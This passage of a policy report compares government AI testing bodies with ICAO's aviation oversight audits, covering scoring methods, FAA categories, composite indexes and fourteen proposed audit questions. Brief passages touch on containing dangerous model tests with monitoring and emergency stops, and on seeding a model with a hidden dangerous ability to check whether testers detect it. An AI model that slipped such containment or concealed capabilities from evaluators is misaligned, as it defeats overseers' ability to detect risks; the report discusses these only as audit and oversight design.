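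The percentage needs a clear base. If a government applies it to the whole programme, a rise in chip prices raises the testing budget for no good reason. If it applies only to grants, the government can avoid funding testing by giving computing time or buying shares instead. The fairest base is probably the narrow sum, with free computing time valued at rental prices, as South Korea does, and chip purchases spread over the chips' useful life. On that base, South Korea's 1% would be about 17 billion won ($13 million) in 2027, close to what CAISSI has.

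No member of the comparison set is confirmed to have adopted such a share for model testing. In the nearest proposal, published in *Science* in 2024, a group of researchers that included Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton called for companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. A third of South Korea's frontier project would be almost 1.6 trillion won, more than 14 times AISI's yearly budget. A testing body could hardly spend that much well in a single year, but the proposal covers all research on making AI safe, and testing would be a small part of it.

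The US Human Genome Project is an older precedent. It set aside 3% and later 5% of its budget for research on the ethical, legal and social effects of its work, and Congress wrote the 5% into law in 1993. This shows that a fixed share can last for many years and that scientists will accept one. But the money mainly funded academic studies, and the researchers had no power to inspect the project. A share for model testing would need to go to a body outside the programme, and the same grant would need to guarantee that body access to the model. Otherwise the builder could meet the target by hiring its own testers, without any independent testing.

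## How aviation audits states' safety oversight

In July 2024 a team from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, spent two weeks auditing the United States. The auditors checked whether the US government could license pilots, supervise airlines and airports, investigate accidents and make companies fix problems that inspectors found, but they didn't inspect any airlines themselves. ICAO had audited China in April. Both audits were part of the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme (USOAP), which has measured governments' ability to oversee aviation since 1999.

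ICAO's auditors can ask to see a state's law, inspection records and training files, whereas most of the figures collected so far for AI evaluation bodies come from what governments choose to publish. The auditors turn hundreds of yes-or-no judgments into a percentage, which ICAO has also compared with each state's air traffic volume.

### Why ICAO began auditing states

ICAO's members agree on international safety standards, but each state has to enforce them at home. By the 1992 ICAO Assembly, there was open concern that some governments weren't doing so. Accidents had been rising since the late 1980s, and growing traffic was likely to increase them further. Compulsory audits began on 1 January 1999.

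The first audits covered personnel licensing, aircraft operations and airworthiness. *ICAO Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme (USOAP)* describes how the programme grew to include air traffic services, accident investigation and aerodromes. From 2005, ICAO audited a state's oversight system as a whole instead of auditing each set of standards separately.

An audit goes out of date, so in January 2013 ICAO launched a programme called continuous monitoring. States now keep information about their oversight in an online system. ICAO uses this information, along with earlier results, traffic levels and accident levels, to decide which states to visit and what to check. According to ICAO, by January 2025 the programme had covered 187 of ICAO's 193 member states, and those 187 oversee 99% of international air traffic.

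### From critical elements to findings

An audit covers eight critical elements, which ICAO considers the building blocks of a safety oversight system.

| Critical element | What the state needs |
|---|---|
| 1. Primary aviation legislation | An aviation law that lets inspectors see companies' facilities and records |
| 2. Specific operating regulations | Detailed rules that match ICAO's standards |
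| 3. State system and functions | Authorities with clear duties, enough qualified staff and enough money |
| 4. Qualified technical personnel | Minimum qualifications, training and training records for technical staff |
| 5. Technical guidance, tools and safety-critical information | Manuals, equipment and transport for inspectors, and guidance for industry |
| 6. Licensing, certification, authorization and approval obligations | Checks before a person or company may start work |
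| 7. Surveillance obligations | Planned inspections of those who already hold a licence or certificate |
| 8. Resolution of safety issues | A process for getting problems fixed on time, by enforcement if necessary |

The first five elements cover what a state has to set up, and the other three cover how the state puts it into practice. Auditors look for these elements in eight areas: legislation, the civil aviation organisation, personnel licensing, aircraft operations, airworthiness, accident investigation, air navigation services, and aerodromes.

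The auditors work through a list of protocol questions, which numbered 790 in the audits of 2022 to 2024. Each question belongs to one critical element and one area. For question 2.051, for example, the auditors check whether the state has a working mechanism for giving each oversight authority enough money to meet its obligations.

A satisfactory answer requires objective evidence, not just an official's assurance. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* defines such evidence as verifiable information that a documented system exists and produces the desired results. For question 2.051, the evidence might be a law entitling the authority to keep its fees, plus recent accounts showing that it received them.

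If the auditors can't get enough evidence, ICAO issues a finding and marks the question "not satisfactory". ICAO gives no partial credit, so a state that has fixed four of the five problems listed in a finding is still marked "not satisfactory" on that question.

The state then writes a corrective action plan for each finding, and ICAO judges whether the plan would solve the problem. The state uploads evidence as it carries out its plans. Once it has completed 75% of them in a technical area, ICAO may send a team on a validation mission to check the fixes. ICAO can check some fixes, such as a new regulation, from its offices. After a mission, the team proposes a new status for each question, and headquarters makes the final decision.

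More audit information has become public over time. Rosenkrans (2008) reported in *Going Public Again* that most countries had chosen to release their results as a one-page chart. Today anyone can compare a state's scores with the global average in ICAO's online viewer, *Safety Audit Results*. ICAO shares the findings behind the scores with other member states through a restricted system, so a government can check another's weaknesses in far more detail than a journalist can.

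### Calculating the score

The effective implementation score is

*Score (%) = satisfactory questions ÷ applicable questions × 100*

Suppose a country doesn't design or build aircraft, so only 700 of the 790 questions apply to it. If it answers 490 satisfactorily, its score is 70%. Fixing 35 findings would raise the score to 75%. But if the country then started building aircraft, another 40 questions might apply. If it answered only 10 of those satisfactorily, its score would fall to 72%, even though its oversight of everything else was as good as before.

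South Africa's score rose from 91.23% in 2023 to a preliminary 95.12% in April 2026. If 700 questions applied, that rise would mean about 27 more satisfactory answers. Some of the rise could come from changes to the questions, because ICAO introduced a new edition of them for audits and validations starting after 1 July 2025.

Every question has the same weight, although a missing document and a missing inspection programme aren't equally dangerous. ICAO therefore also gives states a separate score for "priority" questions, where a bad answer could seriously affect safety in the air or on the runway. Another score covers only critical elements 6 to 8, which are about practice.

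### Results for 2022 to 2024

The global average was 68.67% at the end of 2024, up from 62.47% ten years earlier. This average covers all 159 states that had received at least one audit or other check since 2014, so some of the scores in it could be up to ten years old. In its foreword, however, ICAO presents the average as the result of the latest three years of audits.

| Critical element | 2014 | 2024 | Change in points |
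|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Legislation | 73.9% | 78.3% | +4.4 |
| 2. Regulations | 65.8% | 74.9% | +9.1 |
| 3. State system and functions | 60.8% | 72.6% | +11.8 |
| 4. Qualified technical personnel | 48.5% | 63.2% | +14.7 |
| 5. Guidance and tools | 63.8% | 71.7% | +7.9 |
| 6. Licensing and certification | 69.4% | 74.0% | +4.6 |
| 7. Surveillance | 58.6% | 63.1% | +4.5 |
| 8. Resolution of safety issues | 55.1% | 57.1% | +2.0 |

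States improved much faster at setting up their systems than at using them. The first five elements rose by an average of 9.6 points and the last three by 3.7. Comparing regions only by their laws can hide large differences in oversight. West and Central Africa averages 82.6% for legislation, almost the same as the region that covers Europe and the North Atlantic, but only 35.7% for resolving safety issues, about half the other region's 70.5%.

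Technical personnel scored 15 points below legislation in 2024, against 25 points in 2014. This looks like good progress on staffing, but element 4 is mostly about qualifications and training. Whether a state has enough people comes under element 3, and there the results are worse. ICAO's *Global Aviation Safety Plan* (2025), which covers 2026 to 2028, gives the global scores for three of the questions:

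| What the question asks about | Global score |
|---|---|
| A mechanism to ensure enough money | 67.57% |
| The ability to attract, recruit and keep qualified technical staff | 53.51% |
| A mechanism to ensure enough staff | 41.71% |

States are almost twice as likely to have adequate legislation as to have a working mechanism for staffing the authority that enforces it. ICAO calls the lack of such a mechanism the main obstacle to effective oversight, and partly blames better pay in industry. In aerodrome oversight, 63% of states hadn't ensured that their regulator had enough staff, and 75% hadn't fully carried out their training requirements.

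Even these questions don't record the number of inspectors. ICAO recommends that each state use a method for working out how many it needs, based on the size and complexity of its aviation industry. This avoids requiring the same number of inspectors in Singapore and India, but it also means the score can't be converted into a headcount.

### When one failure outweighs the average

ICAO can issue a public warning, called a significant safety concern, that is separate from a state's audit score. It does so when a state lets someone use a licence, certificate or approval without meeting the minimum requirements, and this creates an immediate risk to international aviation. For example, a state with satisfactory answers to 660 of 700 questions, a score of 94%, could still receive the warning if it let an airline that didn't meet the minimum requirements for its certificate keep flying abroad.

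When an audit raises a concern, ICAO sends the full technical details to the state's aviation authority and to all other members, which can decide whether to restrict flights. The state must report regularly on its progress. ICAO can also raise a concern between audits, after a compulsory request for information. A state that keeps postponing its audit may receive such a request, and eventually a concern, so refusing an audit is not a safe way to protect a good score.

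ICAO tells the public that a concern doesn't necessarily mean a particular airline or airport is unsafe, only that the state's oversight is inadequate. This is hard to reconcile with the formal definition, which requires an immediate safety risk. ICAO's cautious public wording is still reasonable, because it hasn't inspected the airline itself.

ICAO published a significant safety concern about Thailand in June 2015, after an audit that January, and lifted it in October 2017. Japan and South Korea restricted new flights by Thai airlines even before ICAO published the concern. ICAO cannot ground an airline, but its findings gave other governments a reason to act.

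### Setting the score against air traffic

A score of 75% might be adequate for a country with one small airport but worrying for a country with several busy ones. ICAO tried to account for this by comparing each state's score with the score expected for its traffic. This measure is the closest precedent for the capacity ratio, because it relates a government's capacity to the activity it has to oversee.

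A draft of the 2020–2022 edition of ICAO's *Global Aviation Safety Plan* called the measure the safety oversight margin. ICAO takes the traffic and the audit score of every audited state and fits a straight line through them. The line gives a "minimum" score for any level of traffic, and the margin is the state's actual score minus that minimum:

*M = S − (a + bT)*

Here *S* is the state's score, *T* is its traffic, and *a* and *b* define the line. The final version of the plan called the comparison the safety oversight index and expressed it as a ratio, with 1 as the minimum expected. The plan's target was for every state to exceed 1 by 2022.

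For example, suppose the line starts at 60% and rises by 0.05 points for every thousand departures a year.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Departures a year | 20,000 | 500,000 |
| Actual score | 75% | 75% |
| Minimum for that traffic | 61% | 85% |
| Margin | +14 points | −10 points |
| Index | 1.23 | 0.88 |

ICAO calculated the measure separately for three groups of audit areas, with traffic that fits each group:

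- **Operations** covers licensing, aircraft operations and airworthiness, and counts only flights by the state's own airlines.
- **Air navigation** covers aerodromes and air navigation services, and counts all departures from the state, including those by foreign airlines.
- **Support functions** covers legislation, organisation and accident investigation, and also counts all departures.

A tourist island with a busy airport and no airline of its own would therefore have a high minimum for air navigation and a low one for operations. Setting separate minimums is more sensible than dividing everything by a single total.

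The "minimum" shows what is typical for a given amount of traffic, not what is safe, because it is an ordinary regression line, which runs through the middle of the data. Some states will always fall below it. If every state improved by 10 points and ICAO fitted a new line, the line would also rise by 10 points and no state's margin would change. The target of getting every state above 1 could therefore be met only if ICAO kept the line fixed.

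The measure also shares a weakness with the capacity ratio. If Country B lost half its traffic and the line stayed the same, its minimum would fall to 72.5% and its margin would become positive without any improvement in oversight. A straight line also causes problems at high traffic levels, since this one would set an impossible minimum of 110% for a country with a million departures.

The 2026–2028 plan contains no traffic-adjusted target or indicator for oversight. States may still be able to find the calculation in ICAO's online tools, but ICAO no longer uses it to judge progress towards the plan's goals. Mexico Business News' *ICAO Assembly Adopts Global Frameworks for Aviation Safety* reports that member states endorsed the plan at their last Assembly.

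The new plan also drops the previous edition's targets for overall scores. ICAO says that high targets with short deadlines had discouraged low-scoring states, which knew they couldn't reach them. Under the narrower new targets, at least 70% of states should have enough money for oversight by 2028, as measured by question 2.051. Every state should also reach the 2025 global average for qualified accident investigators and aerodrome staff. ICAO has fixed that average at its 2025 level, so every state can in principle reach it, which wouldn't be true if the average rose as states improved.

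### Do higher scores mean fewer accidents?

There is surprisingly little evidence for such an old programme, and most of it comes from ICAO. Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs* quotes a post-2010 ICAO report that found audit scores correlated with accident rates. That report is probably ICAO's *State of Global Safety*, which has a section on USOAP as a safety indicator. It is unconfirmed how strong the correlation was or whether ICAO adjusted it for other factors.

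That adjustment matters because rich countries can usually afford more inspectors and have newer aircraft and better airports. They could have higher scores and fewer accidents even if the inspectors made no difference. A stronger study would follow the same states over time and test whether accidents fell after scores rose, accounting for changes in income, fleets and traffic.

ICAO's more recent evidence is a chart of fatal accidents from 1975 to 2024. It includes an estimate of how many there would have been without further progress, calculated by applying the lowest annual fatal accident rate up to 1999 to each year's traffic. The estimate rose with traffic, while the actual number fell. The chart shows that flying became much safer, but it compares the world with its own past rather than audited states with unaudited ones, of which hardly any remain.

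ICAO acknowledges that technology and other safety measures contributed. In its safety plan for 2020–2022, it credits compulsory ground-proximity warnings with a large drop in crashes into terrain, and collision-avoidance systems with a large drop in mid-air collisions. Airlines would have benefited from both even without audits, although states with good oversight probably enforced the requirements better.

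Accidents are also too rare to test a single state's score. At two accidents per million departures, a country with 50,000 departures a year should expect one accident in ten years and has a 37% chance of having none. If its accident rate were twice as high, it should expect two, but would still have a 14% chance of having none. An accident-free decade therefore doesn't prove that a state's oversight is good.

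ICAO's *Effective Implementation*, which describes the indicator, classes the score as a measure of activity, not outcomes. It also notes that the score covers only audited states and a sample of ICAO's standards. The evidence makes it reasonable to believe that good oversight prevents accidents, but gives no basis for saying how many an extra 10 points would prevent.

### Paperwork, old audits and a shortage of auditors

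The slow progress on surveillance and resolving safety issues supports the complaint that USOAP rewards paperwork. A state can gain points fairly quickly by writing regulations and manuals, whereas running an inspection programme takes years and costs more. ICAO has found that authorities overseeing air navigation often write guidance that copies the protocol questions instead of telling inspectors what to check and how. Such guidance could still satisfy an auditor, even if it is not much help during inspections.

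ICAO's auditors ask about practice as well as paperwork, and they have found that many states have good laws but weak inspections. The problem is mostly with the overall average, in which a point for a manual can make up for a point lost on surveillance.

The age of the audits is a more serious problem. Jackson (2021), in *Internal Audit Report on the Aviation Safety Audit Process*, found that 34% of states had gone more than five years without an audit or other check, including 11% that had gone more than ten. She concluded that this cast doubt on the accuracy of their scores. A score can also mix old and new answers, because a validation mission rechecks only the questions a state previously failed.

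ICAO's later figures suggest how wrong an old score could be. Of 89 pairs of successive audits, 50 ended with a higher score, by 20.8 points on average, and 39 (44%) with a lower one, by 15.3 points. ICAO takes the average change, a rise of 4.9 points, as a sign that the programme works. It tends to visit states where it suspects problems, so the share of scores that fell might be smaller among the rest. Even so, a ten-year-old score is a poor guide to a state's oversight today.

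ICAO carried out 36 full audits between 2022 and 2024, or 12 a year. At that pace, auditing all 193 members once would take 16 years.

The scoring system also gives states a reason to avoid audits. A new audit can lower a state's score, but a validation mission can only raise it or leave it unchanged. Jackson warned that the growing focus on targets and rankings strengthened this incentive. States postponed ten planned activities in 2022–2024, although some surely had good reasons.

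USOAP has staffing problems of its own. In 2021 it had 30 posts, one of them vacant and six meant for people on loan from member states. It could call on 116 qualified auditors, many of whom had other jobs. Only nine could audit accident investigation. One state complained that ICAO had no expert available to check its progress in that area, and feared this would hurt its score. By the end of 2024, 14 auditors could cover accident investigation, but the total number of auditors had fallen to 114.

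The programme's regular budget covered only 65% of its travel, consultants and other non-staff costs from 2017 to 2019. The rest came from savings and commercial income, which ICAO couldn't count on. Jackson considered unstable funding the most serious risk she found.

Checking whether states had fixed their problems was an even larger job than finding them. States had 36,407 open corrective action plans in June 2021. ICAO had never assessed 6,250 of them, and states had changed another 15,110 since ICAO assessed them. States said they had completed about 30% of the plans, but their scores couldn't rise until ICAO confirmed this. The wait frustrated some states, and Jackson thought they might lose the motivation to do more.

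Jackson also looked at conflicts of interest. ICAO's regional offices help states improve, have targets for raising states' scores, and sometimes provide members of the teams that check the improvements. In two of the three validation missions she sampled, a team member came from the regional office responsible for the state being checked. Headquarters makes the final decision on each question, which reduces the risk, and ICAO adopted a formal conflict-of-interest policy in April 2021.

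Overall, Jackson found the programme's procedures well designed and gave it the second-best of four ratings, "some improvement needed". Her rating covers how ICAO runs the audits, but she didn't assess the method itself. She also noted that ICAO measured the programme's success by its activity, such as the number of audits, and recommended adding measures of its impact. ICAO accepted all her recommendations.

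### The American pass-or-fail test

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs its own assessments of foreign aviation authorities. It started the programme in 1992, two years after a Colombian airliner crashed near New York. Like ICAO, the FAA assesses the authority and not the airlines, and it uses the same eight critical elements. But it rates an authority only as Category 1 if it meets ICAO's standards or Category 2 if it doesn't.

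| | USOAP | US assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | All ICAO members | Those whose airlines fly to the US, want to, or sell seats jointly with US airlines |
| Areas | All eight | Licensing, operations and airworthiness |
| Result | A percentage, plus any significant safety concern | Category 1 or 2 |
| Direct consequence | A corrective action plan for each finding | In Category 2, no new flights to the US |

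The FAA moved Mexico to Category 2 in May 2021 and back to Category 1 in September 2023. For nearly 28 months, Mexican airlines could keep their existing US flights but couldn't add new ones, while US airlines could. This gave Mexico's government a much stronger reason to act than a drop of a few points in an ICAO score would have.

The test gives much less information, though. The public couldn't tell from the category whether Mexico was close to passing in 2022 or far off, and a country that barely passes looks the same as one with excellent oversight. The FAA also represents a single country, whose airlines can gain when a foreign competitor's home country fails the test. ICAO answers to all its members, including the US, which makes its audits easier for governments to accept but gives it less power to make them act.

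The two systems can also produce different results for years. The FAA put Thailand in Category 2 in December 2015, six months after ICAO published its significant safety concern. ICAO lifted the concern in 2017, but the FAA didn't restore Category 1 until April 2025. Part of the gap may reflect when Thailand was ready for a new American assessment. The assessments also differ in scope. ICAO had confirmed that the urgent problem was gone, but the FAA needed to see that Thailand's authority met the standards in every area the FAA assessed.

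## Putting the indicators together

ICAO scores each audit as a percentage, and the FAA rates its own assessments pass or fail. Anyone comparing AI evaluation bodies has to decide whether to combine budget, staff, access and published results into a single score or rating, or list them separately in a table.

### A table or a single score

The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (OECD and European Commission, 2008) explains how to combine indicators into a single index. Supporters of doing so think one number can describe something real and will get the attention of ministers and the press. Opponents would stop at a good set of indicators, because they consider the weights used to combine them arbitrary. The handbook doesn't settle the dispute, but it asks anyone who builds an index to explain each choice and test how much it affects the result.

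With three invented countries, it matters a great deal:

| | Arden | Belmar | Corland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly testing budget | $100m | $40m | $10m |
| Technical staff | 100 | 60 | 20 |
| Leading developers' new models tested before release | 0% | 50% | 90% |

These figures have different units, so the analyst first puts them on a common scale. Here a country gets 100 points for a budget of $100 million, a staff of 100 or testing every new model, so the points match the figures in the table. Many indexes instead give the lowest country 0 and the highest 100, but then one very high figure leaves the other scores close together near 0. If the UK's budget (about $80 million) scored 100 and India's (about $0.5 million) scored 0, the US budget of $11 million would score 13. On a logarithmic scale, where each doubling earns the same number of points, it would score 61. The logarithmic scale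 is probably fairer, because a body's first ten testers add more capacity than its last ten.

The handbook also recommends dividing figures by a measure of a country's size, such as population. Fattorini and colleagues found that Singapore rises in their AI ranking when they use per-head figures. Dividing testing capacity this way would be a mistake, since a frontier model takes as much work to test in Singapore as in India.

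The next step is to choose weights, which can reverse the order:

| Weights for money, staff and access | Arden | Belmar | Corland |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-third each | 67 | 50 | 40 |
| 25%, 25%, 50% | 50 | 50 | 53 |
| 20%, 20%, 60% | 40 | 50 | 60 |

With equal weights, Arden leads although it tested no model before release. In the second row, money and staff count as a single theme with the same weight as access. There is a good case for this because a budget pays for staff, so equal weights count much the same thing twice. The three countries then almost tie, and slightly more weight on access reverses the first order.

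A sensitivity test shows how much the ranking depends on the weights. If money and staff share the remaining weight equally, Arden comes first and Corland last when access gets 46% of the weight, but at 51% they swap places. No expert could defend choosing one of those weights over the other. An analyst can also draw the weights at random thousands of times. If every split is equally likely, Arden comes first in about 73% of draws, Corland in 26% and Belmar in 1%. Arden comes first so often because two of the three indicators measure resources, so the 73% isn't the probability that Arden is the best tester.

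Averaging also lets a larger budget make up for a lack of access. Suppose Belmar loses access to every unreleased model. With equal weights, its score falls from 50 to 33, but it can get back to 50 by raising its budget from $40 million to $90 million, without regaining any access. A geometric mean, which here multiplies the three scores and takes the cube root, reduces this problem. With Belmar's original access, Belmar gets 49, Corland 26 and Arden 0, because a single zero makes the product zero. But the method is very sensitive to small changes near zero. If Arden had tested 2% of new models, its score would rise to 27, above Corland's.

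Missing figures are a bigger problem. Suppose Corland stopped publishing its $10 million budget. If the analyst filled the gap with the average of the other two countries, Corland's score would rise from 40 to 60. Averaging its two remaining indicators would give 55. Either way, Corland would overtake Belmar by hiding a weak figure. According to the handbook, no statistical test can show whether figures are missing because of their values, yet most methods for filling gaps assume they aren't. Its rule of thumb is not to drop countries from the analysis when an indicator lacks more than 5% of its values. In the comparison set, including China, six of ten jurisdictions have no confirmed yearly testing budget.

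For now, a table of separate indicators is better than an index. If governments fill most of the gaps, an index could be worth trying, and the Commission's Joint Research Centre has a COIN Tool that applies many of the handbook's methods. Each country's rank should still come with a range and the underlying table.

### Fourteen audit questions

Audit questions can cover what budgets and head counts miss. The questions here follow the USOAP pattern, so each comes with the evidence that would satisfy it. Three carry a flag, and auditors should publish those flags whatever the body's total score.

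| No. | Question | Evidence that would satisfy it | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Has the government formally given the body the job of testing models for dangerous capabilities or failing safeguards? | The law or signed decision, with the risk areas it covers | |
| 2 | Does the body have enough money for its yearly test plan? | The plan with its costs, and accounts showing what the body received and spent | |
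| 3 | Does the body have enough technical staff in each field it covers? | Its method for working out how many it needs, and a dated staff list by field | |
| 4 | Do written terms give the body access to leading developers' models before release? | A law or agreements that state the notice period and the versions provided | |
| 5 | Did the body test most of those developers' new models before release in the past year? | A list of releases, with dated test logs | |
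| 6 | Has the body tested the latest national model before release? | Test logs from before the release, and proof that the tested version is the one that came out | Yes |
| 7 | Does the body define the purpose and method of a test before running it? | Dated plans for several tests that the auditors choose | |
| 8 | Does the body make a serious attempt to bring out a model's full abilities? | Records of the prompts and tools it tried, and scores at two or more token limits | |
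| 9 | Does the body check its automatic scoring? | A comparison with human scoring of a representative sample | |
| 10 | Can the body contain its most dangerous tests? | Network restrictions, records of live monitoring, and a successful emergency-stop drill in the past six months | Yes |
| 11 | Do serious findings quickly reach someone who can act on them? | A procedure that names the official, and dated records of a real case or a drill | Yes |
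| 12 | Does the body test again after a developer reports a fix? | Results of the same attack before and after the fix | |
| 13 | Can the body publish findings that embarrass its government or a developer? | Its publication terms, and a list of reports that anyone blocked or delayed, with reasons | |
| 14 | Does the body disclose its own failures? | Its internal incident log, compared with its public reports | |

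Questions 7 to 9 follow advice in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The flags work like ICAO's significant safety concerns. A body could satisfy 13 of the 14 questions, score 93% and still be flagged because its tests could harm outsiders. AISI would have received that flag for its incident in July 2026. The auditors could have lifted it in October if AISI's later changes had passed a drill.

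Auditors would leave question 6 out of the total for a country without a national model. A government could then avoid the question by not calling any model national. To prevent this, auditors should ask the question about every general-purpose model trained with state grants, equity or computing time. In the UK, that might include models from companies that the Sovereign AI Unit supports.

Auditors should give one percentage for questions 1 to 4, which cover what a government has set up, and another for the ten questions about practice. Otherwise a signed agreement could make up for a test that never took place. Yes-or-no answers also hide differences in size and quality. ICAO separately grades the maturity of states' safety programmes, without affecting their audit scores. It had assessed six states this way by January 2025. AI auditors could add similar grades once they had tried out the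 basic questions.

### Where the aviation method doesn't carry over

ICAO's member states sign a memorandum that obliges them to answer its requests for information. If a state's answer is late or incomplete, ICAO can issue a finding. No treaty creates such a duty for AI, so a government could refuse an audit, or accept one and withhold the most important records.

There are also no agreed technical standards to audit against. The network's best-practice document comes closest, but it covers only automatically scored tests, mostly of capabilities. It excludes safeguard tests, agent tests, uplift studies and the interpretation of results. The network also leaves open whether versions of a test that use less computing power count as good practice. Under question 8, an auditor could therefore check that a body tried two token limits, but couldn't say whether the higher one was high enough. AISI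 says the network will give agents particular attention in its next guidance.

Answers should expire after 12 months. AI models change within months, so a body's ability to test one year's models is weak evidence that it can test the next year's. A state's system for licensing pilots, by contrast, may look much the same after three years. ICAO's pace of 12 full audits a year would be enough to reassess the ten jurisdictions here annually.

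Finally, some of the work is secret. In an essay that AISI summarises, Canada's institute argues that evaluators should be open about their aims and methods but withhold dangerous test material and details of attacks on safeguards. This makes sense for publication, but an auditor would need to see some of the withheld material. Evaluation bodies also hold confidential information from developers, many of them foreign, and may need a developer's consent before sharing it with an auditor. The simplest solution is to include a right of audit in each access agreement from the start.

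### Who could run the audit

| Auditor | What it could verify | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The international network | Technical skill, through shared tests | Members would be judging one another, and India, the UAE and China don't belong |
| The OECD | Legal basis, budgets and staff, through a standard questionnaire | No right to inspect test records |
| A UN body | Everything, if a treaty gave it access | No such body exists |
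| Independent researchers | Laws, published budgets and reports | They see only what is public |
| A national audit office | Spending, test logs and some secret files | It covers one country and may lack AI specialists |

The network has some experience with joint testing. The Australian government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) describes the joint exercise on agents, which the UK, Singapore and Japan led. A tougher version would give each institute the same model, with a dangerous ability hidden in it, and record which institutes found it. That would measure detection directly, though institutes would know they were being tested and might work harder than usual.

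Independence would be harder. The UK government coordinates the network, so Britain would help organise an audit of its own institute. NIST said in February 2026 that its centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that US withdrawal from joint testing has made the network's coordinating role "increasingly nominal". That seems too strong, since the US centre hosted the members in December 2025 and published the Kimi K3 results with AISI in July 2026.

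The OECD already collects related information through its AI policy site, which has an index of how far countries have carried out the OECD's AI recommendation, a monitor of AI incidents, and a system for companies to report on their own safety work. In *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, published on the same site, Tiedrich (2026) writes that experts increasingly agree current evaluations fall short. A questionnaire on evaluation bodies would be a modest addition. But Singapore, India, the UAE and China aren't OECD members, so they would have to take part voluntarily.

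A UN body is the most ambitious option. In September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing before release, and for UN members to consider a new body that would set standards and verify compliance. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Canada and Singapore signed, but the US, China, the UK, France, Japan and India didn't. Without them, the body could audit few of the governments with serious testing programmes. A post on the Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, suggests that the World AI Cooperation Organization proposed by China could start with a framework treaty and add more detailed protocols later. An audit treaty could likewise begin by requiring governments to answer a yearly questionnaire, and add inspections later.

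Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, counts more than 30 signatories and questions the need for a central body. Komaitis points to internet security, where response teams in many countries have shared information through a common forum since 1990. Komaitis also wants accreditation, so that institutes can prove they have the skill and security to handle frontier models. Someone would have to decide which institutes qualify, so even a decentralised system would need something like an audit.

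Other proposals from 2026 mostly concern companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that six American companies have agreed to hire outside auditors. *Frontier AI auditing* recommends an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US board that inspects accounting firms. That idea could work for governments' testers too. The World Internet Conference wants countries to coordinate how they verify safety commitments, and *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) draws on ICAO as a model of shared standards and continuous oversight. Neither sets out an audit of government evaluation bodies.

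An older proposal, made by Trager, Harack and colleagues in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), comes closer. It calls for an International AI Organization that would certify states' jurisdictions rather than individual firms. Certified states could ban certain imports linked to uncertified ones and restrict exports of specialised chips to them. Failing certification would therefore have consequences, as it does under the FAA's system. But a certificate for how well a state regulates AI at home wouldn't necessarily show whether it can test a foreign model. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty under which the network of institutes would oversee audits of models, security and governance, so the institutes' own competence would matter even more.

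For the next few years, the most practical arrangement is probably for national audit offices to answer the 14 questions, using their existing powers to see government files, and for the OECD or a group of researchers to publish the answers side by side. Some offices would be stricter than others, but including one foreign auditor in each team would help with this, at least for the parts that aren't secret.

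### Four members side by side

This table uses figures from the earlier sections. H, M and L stand for high, medium and low confidence, and N means nothing is confirmed. The UK budget gets an H because the science department's May 2026 documents confirmed the older plan.

| | United Kingdom | United States | European Union | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly testing budget | £60m (H) | $11m in 2026 (M) | N | ₹41m on average, upper limit (L) |
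| Technical staff | More than 100 (H) | Budget would cover 33 to 55 (L) | At most 125 (M) | N |
| Leading developers that give access before release | 3, after a lapse in September (M) | 3 (H) | Legal power over 3, use not confirmed (M) | N |
| Reports on one named model in 12 months | 4 (M) | 5 (M) | N | N |
| Yearly state spending on national models, narrow | No named model (M) | $15m (L) | About €7m from the EU's digital programme (L) | ₹3.9bn (L) |
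| Capacity ratio, narrow | Undefined (M) | 0.73 (L) | N | 0.010 (L) |
| National model tested before release | Not applicable (M) | N | N | N |

The table supports the conclusion that AISI has a much larger budget than the US centre. AISI's budget is about seven times as large at current exchange rates, and would still be almost three times as large if Congress provided the $28 million planned for fiscal 2027. The think tank Third Way's *Check Before Launch* puts the US budget at $15 million, which is one reason for the medium mark but doesn't change the conclusion. The table doesn't show that Britain does more testing than the United States, because it excludes American defence and intelligence laboratories and AISI's budget includes grants.

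India has allocated almost 100 times as much to building national models as to safe and trusted AI. Its testing capacity could be larger than this suggests if universities contribute people and computers that nobody has counted. The US ratio of 0.73 isn't evidence of a better balance, because it leaves out private spending.

The EU's 125 is only an upper limit, so it does not establish that the EU has more testers than AISI. The difference of one report between the UK and the US can't be interpreted without looking at what the reports contain. An N in the table does not mean "none". For the US, the EU and India, the last row shows only that no test of a national model before release has been confirmed.

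### Better marks without better testing

Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target. ICAO has already seen a version of this, with some aviation authorities writing guidance by copying its audit questions. Governments could do much the same with the indicators in this report.

| What a government could do | Check |
|---|---|
| Rename an existing cyber or research team as model testers | Read job descriptions and count only people who spend at least half their time on tests |
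| Announce a large sum over several years and spend it slowly | Use actual spending for a single year |
| Sign access agreements and rarely use them | Compare release dates with test logs |
| Test an early version of the national model the day before release | Match the version and require at least 10 working days |
| Test many models with low token limits | Ask for scores at two limits |
| Split one study into several reports | Count pairs of a model and a risk area |
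| Cut or relabel model spending to raise the ratio | Publish the sums themselves, at all three widths |
| Leave weak figures unpublished | Enter "not published" and don't fill the gap with an average |
| Write procedures that copy the audit questions | Ask for records of a recent case |
| Postpone the next audit | Let old answers expire |

The best general check is for auditors to choose which tests to examine without telling the body in advance. A body can prepare one model evaluation to impress auditors, but it would struggle to do that for all of them.

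Manipulation would be hardest to detect if a government steered its testers towards questions with reassuring answers. They might test weaker models, or spend most of their time on subjects where nobody expects trouble, while budget, staff and publications all looked healthy. Giving the testers a model with a hidden dangerous ability, to see whether they find it, would expose some of this. So would comparing their findings with what outsiders later discover.

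### Do capable states see more problems?

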